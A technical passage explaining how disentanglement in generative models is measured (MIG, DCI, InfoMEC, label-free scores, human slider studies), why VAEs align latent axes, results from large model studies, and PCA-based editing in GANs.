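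The standard test sets contain every combination of a short list of factor values. The simplest, dSprites, consists of black-and-white pictures of a single flat shape. It combines three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 images (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*). Shapes3D covers every combination of its six factors. Cars3D shows rendered car models from different heights and directions. MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object, and its factors include the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the arm's position. One version consists of real photographs, which have exact labels because the experimenters controlled the arm and the camera.

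For ordinary photographs, someone would have to decide what the factors are and then measure each one in thousands of pictures, and some, such as the exact angle of a lamp, can't be read from a snapshot. Locatello and colleagues point out that all six scores they studied need either many labels or the complete process that generated the data. They add that the true factors may be hard to identify, especially in data that people interpret less easily than images. Even on an artificial dataset, a score covers only the listed factors. Chen and colleagues treated shape in dSprites and the person's identity in a set of rendered faces as noise, so their results don't show whether any coordinate captured either one.

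### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, starts from the information that each coordinate $z_j$ carries about each factor $s_k$:

$$I(z_j; s_k) = H(s_k) - H(s_k \mid z_j).$$

Here $H(s_k)$ is the entropy of the factor, the uncertainty about its value before anyone looks at the coordinate, and $H(s_k \mid z_j)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Four equally likely head poses have an entropy of 2 bits. A coordinate that narrows them down to two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit. For each factor, MIG takes the most informative coordinate, subtracts the runner-up and divides by the entropy. With $K$ factors,

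$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; s_k) - I(z_{(2)}; s_k)}{H(s_k)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two most informative coordinates for factor $k$. If a factor has 2 bits of entropy and its two best coordinates carry 1.5 and 0.3 bits, it scores $(1.5 - 0.3)/2 = 0.6$.

Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest coordinate's information about a factor from the highest coordinate's to penalize codes that are rotated or that store a factor twice. For example, rotating a perfect two-coordinate code by 45 degrees makes both coordinates equally informative about pose, so the gap falls to zero.

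The gap does not measure whether a coordinate mixes several factors. Suppose one coordinate takes 16 values, one for each combination of four poses and four lightings, and the other coordinates carry no information. That coordinate determines both factors completely, so MIG is 1. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this failure on simple data about reaching movements, where strong compression gathered all the factors in one coordinate and MIG became large. The gap can also be zero when no coordinate mixes factors. If a code stores a head's direction as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and the head can face 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, each coordinate carries 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to specify the direction, so the gap is zero.

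Published MIG values are not always comparable, either. Chen and colleagues used random samples from each image's latent distribution. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the mean, takes 10,000 images and sorts each coordinate's values into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions, and the sampled one is lower because sampling adds noise. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) uses the name MIG for a formula that divides by the total information in all the coordinates instead of the entropy. In the example above, that would change 0.6 to 0.67 if the remaining coordinates carried no information. The number of bins also affects the score. If the bins are so narrow that every image has its own, any coordinate appears to determine every factor.

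### DCI and InfoMEC

Eastwood and Williams introduced DCI in 2018, and the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One first trains a predictor of each factor from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate was to each prediction. Let $R_{jk}$ be the importance of coordinate $j$ for factor $k$. The disentanglement of a coordinate depends on how unevenly it divides its importance among the $K$ factors:

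$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk} \log_K P_{jk}, \qquad P_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_{m} R_{jm}}.$$

With two factors, a coordinate whose importances are $(1, 0)$ scores 1, one with $(0.9, 0.1)$ scores about 0.53, and one with $(0.5, 0.5)$ scores 0. The model's score is the average of these coordinate scores, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the coordinates, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. The 16-valued coordinate that gets a perfect MIG would get a disentanglement score of 0 if the predictor gives it equal importance for pose and lighting.

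*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) argues that completeness should not be part of the definition of disentanglement, because forcing a factor into a single coordinate can make the representation less useful. For example, the $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ code uses two coordinates for an angle because a single coordinate for the full circle would have to jump somewhere.

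*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proposed InfoMEC, which replaces DCI's predictor importances with mutual information. Mutual information captures both linear and nonlinear relations, whereas the regression weights used in linear DCI miss nonlinear ones. Nonlinear DCI commonly counts how often decision trees split on a coordinate, which doesn't measure how much information the coordinate carries. DCI's predictor also fits all the coordinates together, so if two coordinates both encode pose, it may use one and give the other no importance, hiding the duplication.

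InfoMEC has separate scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. Modularity and compactness start from a table of normalised information, $N_{kj} = I(s_k; z_j)/H(s_k)$, with a row for each of the $K$ factors and a column for each of the $d$ active coordinates. Modularity asks how much of each column's total lies in its largest entry:

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \frac{\max_k N_{kj}}{\sum_k N_{kj}} - \frac{1}{K}}{1 - \frac{1}{K}}.$$

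Subtracting $1/K$ and rescaling makes the lowest possible score 0. Compactness uses the same formula with rows and columns swapped. Suppose $z_1$ carries 0.8 of the information about pose and 0.2 of the information about lighting, while $z_2$ carries none about pose and 0.9 about lighting. The column shares are 0.8 and 1, so modularity is $(0.9 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8$. The row shares are 1 and 0.82, which give a compactness of 0.82. Explicitness measures how simply the coordinates together encode each factor, so it can't be computed from this table of single coordinates.

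Hsu and colleagues also avoid bins for continuous coordinates. They estimate the information from distances between neighbouring data points, after showing that binned estimates vary greatly with the choice of bins. Measuring modularity and compactness separately mattered for their own model, which scored 0.99 on modularity but only 0.53 on compactness on Shapes3D. The model allows each coordinate only a few distinct values, and a single coordinate with five values cannot represent a factor with ten. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) concludes that perfect modularity and perfect compactness are incompatible in its own setting, and prioritizes modularity.

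### Disagreements between scores

The choice of score matters little if the scores agree in practice. Locatello and colleagues compared six scores across thousands of trained models. All except the one called Modularity tended to rise and fall together, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed especially well, although MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Presumably the models that mixed factors within a coordinate also tended to spread factors across coordinates.

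Disentanglement scores agree too loosely to be relied on for choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues picked the training settings that did best on one score, then compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one from a different random start. The picked settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the comparison used the same score and dataset, and in 62.6% when it used a different score.

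*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, tested scores on artificial representations with known properties. In one test, each factor occupied several coordinates, and no coordinate held more than one factor. Scores that rely on a predictor gave different results depending on the type of predictor. This can happen if a factor equals $u^2$ and a coordinate stores $u$, spread evenly around zero. A linear predictor then gives the coordinate no weight, while a decision tree can recover the factor from it almost perfectly. The review also found that information-based scores had trouble with nonlinear relations. Bending or stretching a coordinate invertibly doesn't change the exact mutual information, so the estimates are presumably at fault. For instance, bins of equal width can put most values of a stretched coordinate in the same bin.

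### Must the factors lie along the coordinates?

MIG, DCI disentanglement and InfoMEC's modularity all score a representation along the model's own latent axes. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) argues that this is unfair to some models. A standard VAE's uncorrelated latent distributions encourage the factors to line up with the axes. Other autoencoders only make the codes of the whole dataset (the "aggregate posterior") match a standard Gaussian, which has no preferred axes, so their training doesn't encourage this alignment.

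Saha and colleagues therefore look for the factor directions before they compute a score:

1. Encode many images that share one value of a factor, while all the other factors vary.
2. Apply PCA to the codes and keep the direction of *least* variance.
3. Repeat this for other values of the factor, and find the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i (u^\top u_i)^2$, where the $u_i$ are the directions from step 2.

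They then project the codes onto the directions for all the factors and compute MIG as usual. On Shapes3D, the average MIG of an autoencoder called AVAE rose from 0.08 to 0.67. It overtook β-TCVAE, a VAE trained to have independent coordinates, whose average rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. The change was smaller on dSprites, where AVAE rose from 0.02 to 0.20 and β-TCVAE fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

The experiment shows that a representation can have a low MIG and still have a well-organised linear structure. But the procedure uses labels to find its directions, so the new score doesn't show that anyone could find them without labels. The directions are also suited to reading a factor, but not necessarily to editing it. In the skewed code $(p + l,\; l)$ from the first section, fixing pose leaves variation only along $(1, 1)$, so the method returns $(1, -1)$. This direction reads pose alone, but moving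 along it also changes the lighting. The same directions work for both reading and editing when the directions for all the factors are perpendicular and span the latent space. AVAE's six directions in its six-dimensional space were nearly perpendicular, and edits along them looked clean, except that object colour changed slightly with shape.

Nelson and colleagues' first theorem gives another reason not to rely on raw coordinates. If retraining reproduces a representation only up to a rotation, two equally good runs can have very different MIG values.

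### Scores without labels

A useful score for photographs would have to work without known factors. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities already available from training, such as the reconstruction error, could replace label-based scores. They found some correlations between the two but no consistent pattern.

In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020) observe that people can quickly see what a disentangled coordinate does. They generate 10,000 pairs of images, where the latent vectors in each pair differ in one coordinate. They then subtract one image from the other and train a network to identify the changed coordinate from the difference. The disentanglement score is the network's accuracy on new pairs. For dSprites and Shapes3D, they train the network on only 1% of the pairs, because with plenty of examples it might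 learn to recognise even confusing changes.

Zhu and colleagues compared their label-free score with the FactorVAE score, a label-based measure that fixes one factor and checks whether the coordinate that varies least identifies it. The correlation across models was 0.818 on Shapes3D and 0.555 on dSprites. The dSprites correlation was lower largely because some models did not encode shape and rotation but separated position and size well. These models received high label-free scores because the score cannot detect missing factors without labels. Excluding these models raised the correlation on dSprites to 0.785.

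A coordinate can also have a recognisable effect without having a single meaning. If one coordinate always turns the head and moves the lamp in the same direction, and another always moves them in opposite directions, a network may learn to distinguish the two coordinates even though each changes both objects. A higher score may not mean cleaner edits either. On CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, a VAE got the highest score, 75.0, although its smile coordinate also changed the skin texture. Zhu and colleagues' own GAN scored 70.3, but they judged its edits to be cleaner.

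Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine several earlier VAE objectives in one model and propose a label-free index for judging the result. Their main procedure varies one coordinate at a time and records the variance of every output feature, which is a pixel in an image or a column in a table. This gives a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ki}$ is the response of feature $i$ to coordinate $k$. The core of the index is

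$$\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big|\,|A_{ki}| - |A_{ji}|\,\big|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i \big(|A_{ki}| + |A_{ji}|\big)}.$$

The index equals 1 if no feature responds to more than one coordinate, and 0 if all the coordinates affect the same features equally. Two coordinates with responses $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ give $1/3$. Two further multipliers lower the index if the coordinates affect only some of the features or if one coordinate dominates. Lang and colleagues match up coordinates that have changed places between training runs, then average the matrices over the runs.

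They report that models with a higher index consistently score higher on two label-based measures, but their results include exceptions. On an artificial table with 15 columns and four factors, one type of VAE had a lower index than another (0.37 against 0.63) but scored slightly higher on both label-based measures. On real data, even their own model scored only 0.18 for handwritten digits, 0.12 for CelebA and 0.08 for gene activity.

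Lang and colleagues attribute low scores on real data partly to factors that affect overlapping features, since one gene can take part in several biological processes. Pose and lighting also affect overlapping features in a portrait, so a perfectly disentangled face code would still score well below 1. The index may help compare models on a dataset where separate factors affect separate columns, but a low value for an image model is poor evidence of entanglement. Lang and colleagues describe the index as a non-causal proxy.

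### Can people use the coordinates?

None of these scores involves a person, although interpretability is one of the main reasons for wanting disentangled coordinates. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested interpretability with human participants. Participants adjusted sliders, one for each latent coordinate, to make a generated image match a target image. On artificial data, a match meant 90% agreement, and participants could skip a problem after 30 seconds. The researchers expected people to match the images faster and more reliably if they understood what each slider did.

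The study used dSprites and a set of curves called Sinelines, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose five sliders were the true factors.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
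| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

The scores and the human results rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. On dSprites, a rise in MIG from 0.03 to 0.09 accompanied an increase of 36 percentage points in problems solved, while the further rise to a perfect MIG accompanied an increase of only 24. Three models per dataset are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, and the VAE's differences from the other two were only marginally significant. Still, coordinates with a MIG of 0.09 can clearly be useful to people.

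Ross and colleagues also tested a simpler task, in which people looked at sample images for one coordinate and guessed whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. This task failed to separate good models from bad ones. On Sinelines, with sample images grouped by value, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they were matching pictures without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still images, because a wave with a phase near 0 looks the same as one with a phase near $2\pi$. Researchers often assess coordinates by looking at rows of images like these, so the result also casts doubt on that practice.

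Handwritten digits have no complete list of true factors, so the sliders gave information that MIG and DCI could not. People solved 38% of problems with an ordinary autoencoder, 62% with β-TCVAE and 73% with a model trained with digit labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate control. These figures probably understate the gap, because the study excluded anyone who solved no problems, which removed more people from the hardest models. In a separate session with ten students, only 20% on average could name any of the autoencoder's coordinates, while all of them could name at least one coordinate of each of the other two models.

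All of these models had five or ten coordinates. Ross and colleagues expect sliders to become overwhelming with many tens or hundreds of coordinates, and suspect that people can't hold a 100-coordinate representation in working memory unless only a few coordinates matter at a time.

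## Do models trained to disentangle succeed?

Models trained to disentangle succeed only some of the time. They usually score higher than ordinary autoencoders on standard test sets, but their scores vary widely between training runs, and researchers have not found a reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Their success also depends partly on how the test sets were built.

### The training objectives

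Most of these models are VAEs with a modified objective. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the mean and variance that the encoder gives coordinate $j$ for an image. If $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian, the penalty in the VAE objective is

$$L_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

If a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, its penalty is zero and it carries no information. Reducing its standard deviation to 0.1 raises the penalty to 1.8, and also moving its mean to 1 raises it to 2.3. Training therefore favors a more precise coordinate only when the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the added penalty.

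The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number $\beta$, usually greater than 1, which limits how much information the code can carry. A small calculation shows which factors suffer. Suppose that moving a coordinate by one unit changes the image by a squared distance of $c^2$. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then adds $c^2\sigma^2$ to the squared reconstruction error. With the means and the decoder held fixed, the total loss is lowest when

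$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2c^2}.$$

A large $\beta$ blurs subtle factors first. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 increases the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.04 for a strong factor with $c^2 = 50$, but from 0.2 to 0.5 for a subtle one with $c^2 = 2$.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between coordinates more directly. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The average penalty splits into three parts:

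$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The term $I(x;z)$ is the information the code carries about the image. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero only if the coordinates are independent. For two jointly Gaussian coordinates with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 when $\rho = 0.9$. The last sum measures how far each coordinate's own distribution is from a standard Gaussian.

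The β-VAE penalizes all three parts of the KL term more heavily, including the information needed for reconstruction. β-TCVAE puts extra weight on the total correlation alone, and FactorVAE adds a total-correlation penalty to the ordinary VAE objective. FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with adversarial training, while β-TCVAE uses a biased estimate from random samples.

Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that the β-VAE reconstructs images less faithfully than a standard VAE. One remedy is to set a target $C$ for the information penalty and raise it gradually during training, so that the code can hold more detail. Lang and colleagues combine such a target with a total-correlation penalty. They argue that strong compression suits images because pixels are highly redundant, but can discard useful signal from a table with only a few columns.

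It isn't obvious why any of these penalties would make a factor line up with a single coordinate. If the codes for the whole dataset follow a standard Gaussian, their total correlation is zero in every rotated basis.

### Why a VAE has preferred axes

The ideal VAE objective does not favour any rotation. If the encoder rotates every code and the decoder reverses the rotation, the reconstructions are the same, and so is the distance from a standard Gaussian. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the axes that VAEs prefer in practice to a simplification in the usual implementation. The encoder outputs a variance for each coordinate but no covariances, so its noise can be stretched only along the axes. They assume that designers chose this diagonal form for computational convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

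Their argument has four main steps:

1. **Switch off unused coordinates.** Each coordinate is assumed to be either active, with a variance far below 1, or switched off, with a mean near 0, a variance near 1 and no effect on the decoder. The penalty then reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1)$ over the active coordinates. Rotation does not change $\sum_j \mu_j^2$, so fixing the penalty also fixes the product of the variances.
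2. **Measure the damage from noise.** Near a given code, noise $\varepsilon$ changes the output by about $J\varepsilon$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. If $c_j$ is the $j$-th column of $J$, the expected squared error is $\sum_j \sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2$.
3. **Distribute the noise.** For a fixed product of variances, this sum is smallest when all its terms are equal. Coordinates with large effects on the image therefore get less noise. The minimum depends on the product of the column lengths $\|c_j\|$.
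4. **Choose the rotation.** Rotating the latent space changes the column lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. The noise therefore does the least damage when the Jacobian has orthogonal columns.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that has two latent coordinates and three outputs. One coordinate changes the outputs by $(4, -3, 5)$ per unit and the other by $(1, 1, -1)$, so the squared column lengths are 50 and 3. If the product of the two standard deviations is $P$, the lowest noise error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3}\,P$, or about $24.5P$. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest error to $52.4P$. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, and a rotation of about 5 degrees makes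 them orthogonal and reduces the lowest error to $23.2P$.

The argument works only if the Jacobian's singular values are distinct. When its columns are orthogonal, these values are the columns' lengths. If two orthogonal columns have the same length, they stay orthogonal under any rotation of the two coordinates, so the noise has the same effect whichever pair of axes the model uses. PCA has the same problem when two eigenvalues are equal. The theorem for a whole dataset also uses the logarithm of the noise error instead of the error itself, and Rolínek and colleagues admit that this makes the argument somewhat indirect.

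Their experiments support the explanation. On dSprites, a β-VAE averaged 0.33 on a variant of MIG, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary autoencoder. When the β-VAE's encoder could also output covariances, its score fell to 0.12, and its decoder's columns were not much closer to orthogonal than a random decoder's. The experiments also support the assumption about unused coordinates. On all five datasets, the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true one for at least the last 90% of training.

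Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, prove that a simplified linear VAE aligns its coordinates with the data's principal components. A nonlinear VAE does something similar locally, so its axes can follow a curved dataset. But the axes still depend on how the data vary, so they match the factors only if the factors happen to produce variation along those directions.

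### Results from 12,000 models

The explanation suggests that success should depend on the dataset, and it does not guarantee that training will reach the best solution. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable the methods are by training more than 12,000 models. They compared six methods: β-VAE, a β-VAE variant whose information target rises gradually, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between coordinates. They trained each method on seven datasets, using six regularisation strengths and 50 random starts per strength. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour or complex backgrounds, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB, which contains images of toys. All models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates, and the researchers scored each model with six metrics.

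Averaged over the tests, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random start. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best.

The penalties made random samples from the latent distributions less correlated, but the means, which serve as the representation, generally became more correlated as regularisation increased. The exception was the form of DIP-VAE that directly penalises covariance between the means. A model can therefore satisfy its training penalty while the representation people use becomes less independent.

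Large differences between runs would matter less if a user could recognise the best run. Locatello and colleagues looked for a regularisation strength that worked well in general and did not find one. They also chose settings on one labelled dataset and used them on another. The chosen settings matched or beat a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials when the metric stayed the same, and in 54.9%, barely above chance, when the metric changed too. Good settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured variant, but even there a user could not tell from them which random start had worked.

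The study also tested the common claim that disentangled representations make later tasks learnable from fewer examples. For each model, the researchers divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is limited evidence against the claim, because few of the models were well disentangled and the only task was to recover the factors.

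### Small changes to the images

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether VAEs succeed on standard datasets because the factors already line up with the main local directions of variation. In Shapes3D, for example, wall colour and floor colour change different pixels, so the columns for these two factors are orthogonal. The researchers altered the images to favour different axes without changing the factors:

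1. They trained several β-VAEs on the original images and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled, according to MIG.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based on its factor values. The patterns made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones.
3. They trained new models from scratch on the altered images.

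No pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D. As a control, the researchers added random noise within the same limits. The table gives the mean MIG over ten runs on Shapes3D.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
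| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The β-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, which is what an ordinary autoencoder scored on the original images. SlowVAE has a theoretical guarantee that it can recover factors from ordered data such as video, but its score also fell sharply. PCL, a nonlinear ICA method that also relies on changes over time, was unaffected. It is not a VAE and doesn't use the noise mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues identified.

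The results on dSprites are less clear. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. For FactorVAE, random noise lowered the score more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between dSprites images, which noise can hide.

Retuning the models on the altered Shapes3D images restored some of the lost performance, but only with regularisation so strong that the models began to switch off coordinates they needed. The alterations were designed to make the models fail, so they do not show that natural images cause the same failure. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the test sets.

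### Factors that occur together

Real factors also tend to be correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) uses the example of height and foot length. A VAE with independent latent coordinates, one for each factor, would generate very tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. The paper proves that when the true factors are dependent, a model whose latent distribution treats its coordinates as independent can match the data perfectly only with an entangled representation. With correlated factors, entangled models therefore fit better than disentangled ones, whereas in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues the two can fit equally well.

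To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues introduced correlations between pairs of factors in Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. Their study covered 4,260 models, 2,880 of them trained without supervision. They used an entanglement score that is higher when two factors are harder to separate. When object size and viewing angle were most strongly correlated in Shapes3D, that pair had an average score of 0.38, while the median for the uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. Without the correlation, the same pair scored 0.08. The strongest correlation had a much smaller effect on the other datasets, raising the pair's score from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D.

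In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, in which size and angle changed together, and another followed departures from that trend. PCA would choose the same kind of axes. Overall disentanglement scores were not enough to reveal this entanglement, because they average over all factors and a single entangled pair changes the average little.

The models still had useful information about the separate factors. One model could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data, and its codes for these images extended the grid formed by the training codes. Both factors were arranged in an orderly way, but not along the latent axes.

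Labeling every factor does not solve the problem if the training objective still requires the parts of the code to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts cannot fully represent correlated factors. If height helps predict foot length, a part that encodes height also helps predict a part that encodes foot length. The paper's method trains the parts to be independent given the factor labels, so they can share the correlation in the data but nothing more. Its models were more robust when the correlation changed.

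### Image pairs and a few labels

Pairs of related images can provide much of the missing information without factor labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) train models on pairs in which some factors differ and others stay the same, without labeling which ones changed. For example, two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm may show different joint angles but the same background and lighting.

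Ada-GVAE encodes both images and measures how much the two distributions differ in each coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the method treats only the third coordinate as changed. It averages the distributions for the other two coordinates and reconstructs both images from the result. This penalises rotated codes. If only lighting changes but two coordinates each mix lighting with pose, both coordinates must change, and averaging either one loses information.

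The accompanying theorem guarantees recovery of the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. It assumes unlimited data, a smooth and invertible image-generating process, independent factors and a known, constant number of changes per pair. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs. Locatello, Poole and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice, and they tested the approach with more than 15,000 models on five datasets. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), which covers the same work, reports that the pair-based models consistently outperformed the unsupervised ones. The pair-based models usually did best with $\beta = 1$, so they did not need the extra compression that harms reconstruction in a β-VAE.

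Training on pairs also helped when the factors were correlated. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one factor, while preserving the correlation. On Shapes3D, these models often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score, even with the strongest correlation. However, the researchers built the pairs from datasets in which every factor was labeled. Filming a robot arm can produce similar pairs, but it isn't possible to photograph the same person with only their age or sex changed.

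A representation can also be corrected after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two coordinates that contained the correlated factors, used linear regression to predict the factors from them, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for the strongest Shapes3D correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. For a weaker correlation, 100 labelled images cut the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the uncorrelated pairs. The representation therefore already contained the information in a nearly linear form, and the labels were mainly needed to find the right axes. The correction failed when the correlation was spread over more than two coordinates, or when a factor such as object colour had no natural order. A nonlinear predictor helped in those cases.

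*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) finds that a very small labelled set is enough to choose good models from a collection trained without supervision. Using the labels during training gives better results, and both approaches work with labels that are imprecise or cover only some of the factors.

### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent VAEs still trade off disentanglement against reconstruction, and their results still vary between training runs. Lang and colleagues compared their combined objective with five other VAEs on seven datasets and reported that theirs had the best overall balance between disentanglement and reconstruction. They average over several training runs, which makes the interpretation more stable but multiplies the compute needed. Their largest images were 64 pixels on a side, so the comparison provides little evidence about high-resolution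 image generators.

Other researchers now build specific assumptions into training instead of relying on the accidental effect of diagonal noise. Rolínek and colleagues had called for direct control over the decoder's orthogonality, which Simon and colleagues' 2026 method provides by penalizing the Jacobian. Acartürk and colleagues instead use data from interventions. Both approaches make it clearer when a model should recover individual factors, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from artificial data and controlled images.

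For text, the network's structure can provide the assumption. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, trained a VAE with separate latent variables for a sentence's content and the arrangement of that content. The model learned to separate meaning from syntax without labels. In tests that transferred one or the other between sentences, it matched an earlier supervised model that used 50,000 annotated examples. The model separates two broad kinds of information, which is much easier than finding a direction for every factor.

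Diffusion models can reduce the loss of image quality. An encoder computes a short code for each image, and a denoising network generates the image from that code and random noise. The noise can supply fine detail that the code leaves out, so a short code should harm image quality less than it does in a VAE. But better image quality does not determine which axes the code uses, because the encoder can rotate every code and the denoising network can reverse the rotation without changing the images. Training still needs something that distinguishes the coordinates, such as separate noise for each one, a network that processes them separately, or pairs of images with shared factors.

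## What does PCA find in an image generator?

PCA finds directions in image generators that often have clear visual effects, such as turning a head or changing the lighting, but many change several properties at once. Unlike the VAEs in the previous section, most of these generators were trained only to produce realistic images, with no reward for disentangled coordinates. Researchers compute the directions after training, look at what each one does and name the useful ones.

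*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applied PCA to StyleGAN, its successor StyleGAN2, and BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen category, such as huskies.

### From random codes to sliders

PCA can't find meaningful directions in a GAN's random input, but it can in StyleGAN's intermediate space W, where some directions vary much more than others. Let $M$ be the mapping network that turns the input into a point in W. The method for StyleGAN has four steps:

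1. Draw a million random vectors $z_i$.
2. Compute $w_i = M(z_i)$ for each one.
3. Apply PCA to the $w_i$ and store the components as the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. To edit the image with latent vector $w$, choose a vector of slider settings $x$, compute $w' = w + Vx$, and generate a new image from $w'$.

All the sliders start at zero, so raising just the second entry of $x$ moves the image along only the second component. The PCA takes about two minutes on a desktop computer and uses no images. It therefore ranks directions by how much $w$ varies along them, which may not match how much the image changes.

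BigGAN has no equivalent of W, so Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the output $y$ of its first linear layer, the earliest point where some directions vary more than others. They then need directions in the input space that produce the same changes. For each component $v_k$, they compute every sample's coordinate $x_j^k = v_k^\top (y_j - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean output, and use linear regression to find the matching input direction:

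$$u_k = \arg\min_{u} \sum_j \big\| u\, x_j^k - z_j \big\|^2.$$

An edit is then $z' = z + Ux$, where the $u_k$ are the columns of $U$.

If the layer computes $y = Az + b$ and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, the regression's solution is $u_k = A^\top v_k / \lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $v_k$. Then $A u_k = v_k$, so a step along $u_k$ moves the layer's output exactly along the component $v_k$.

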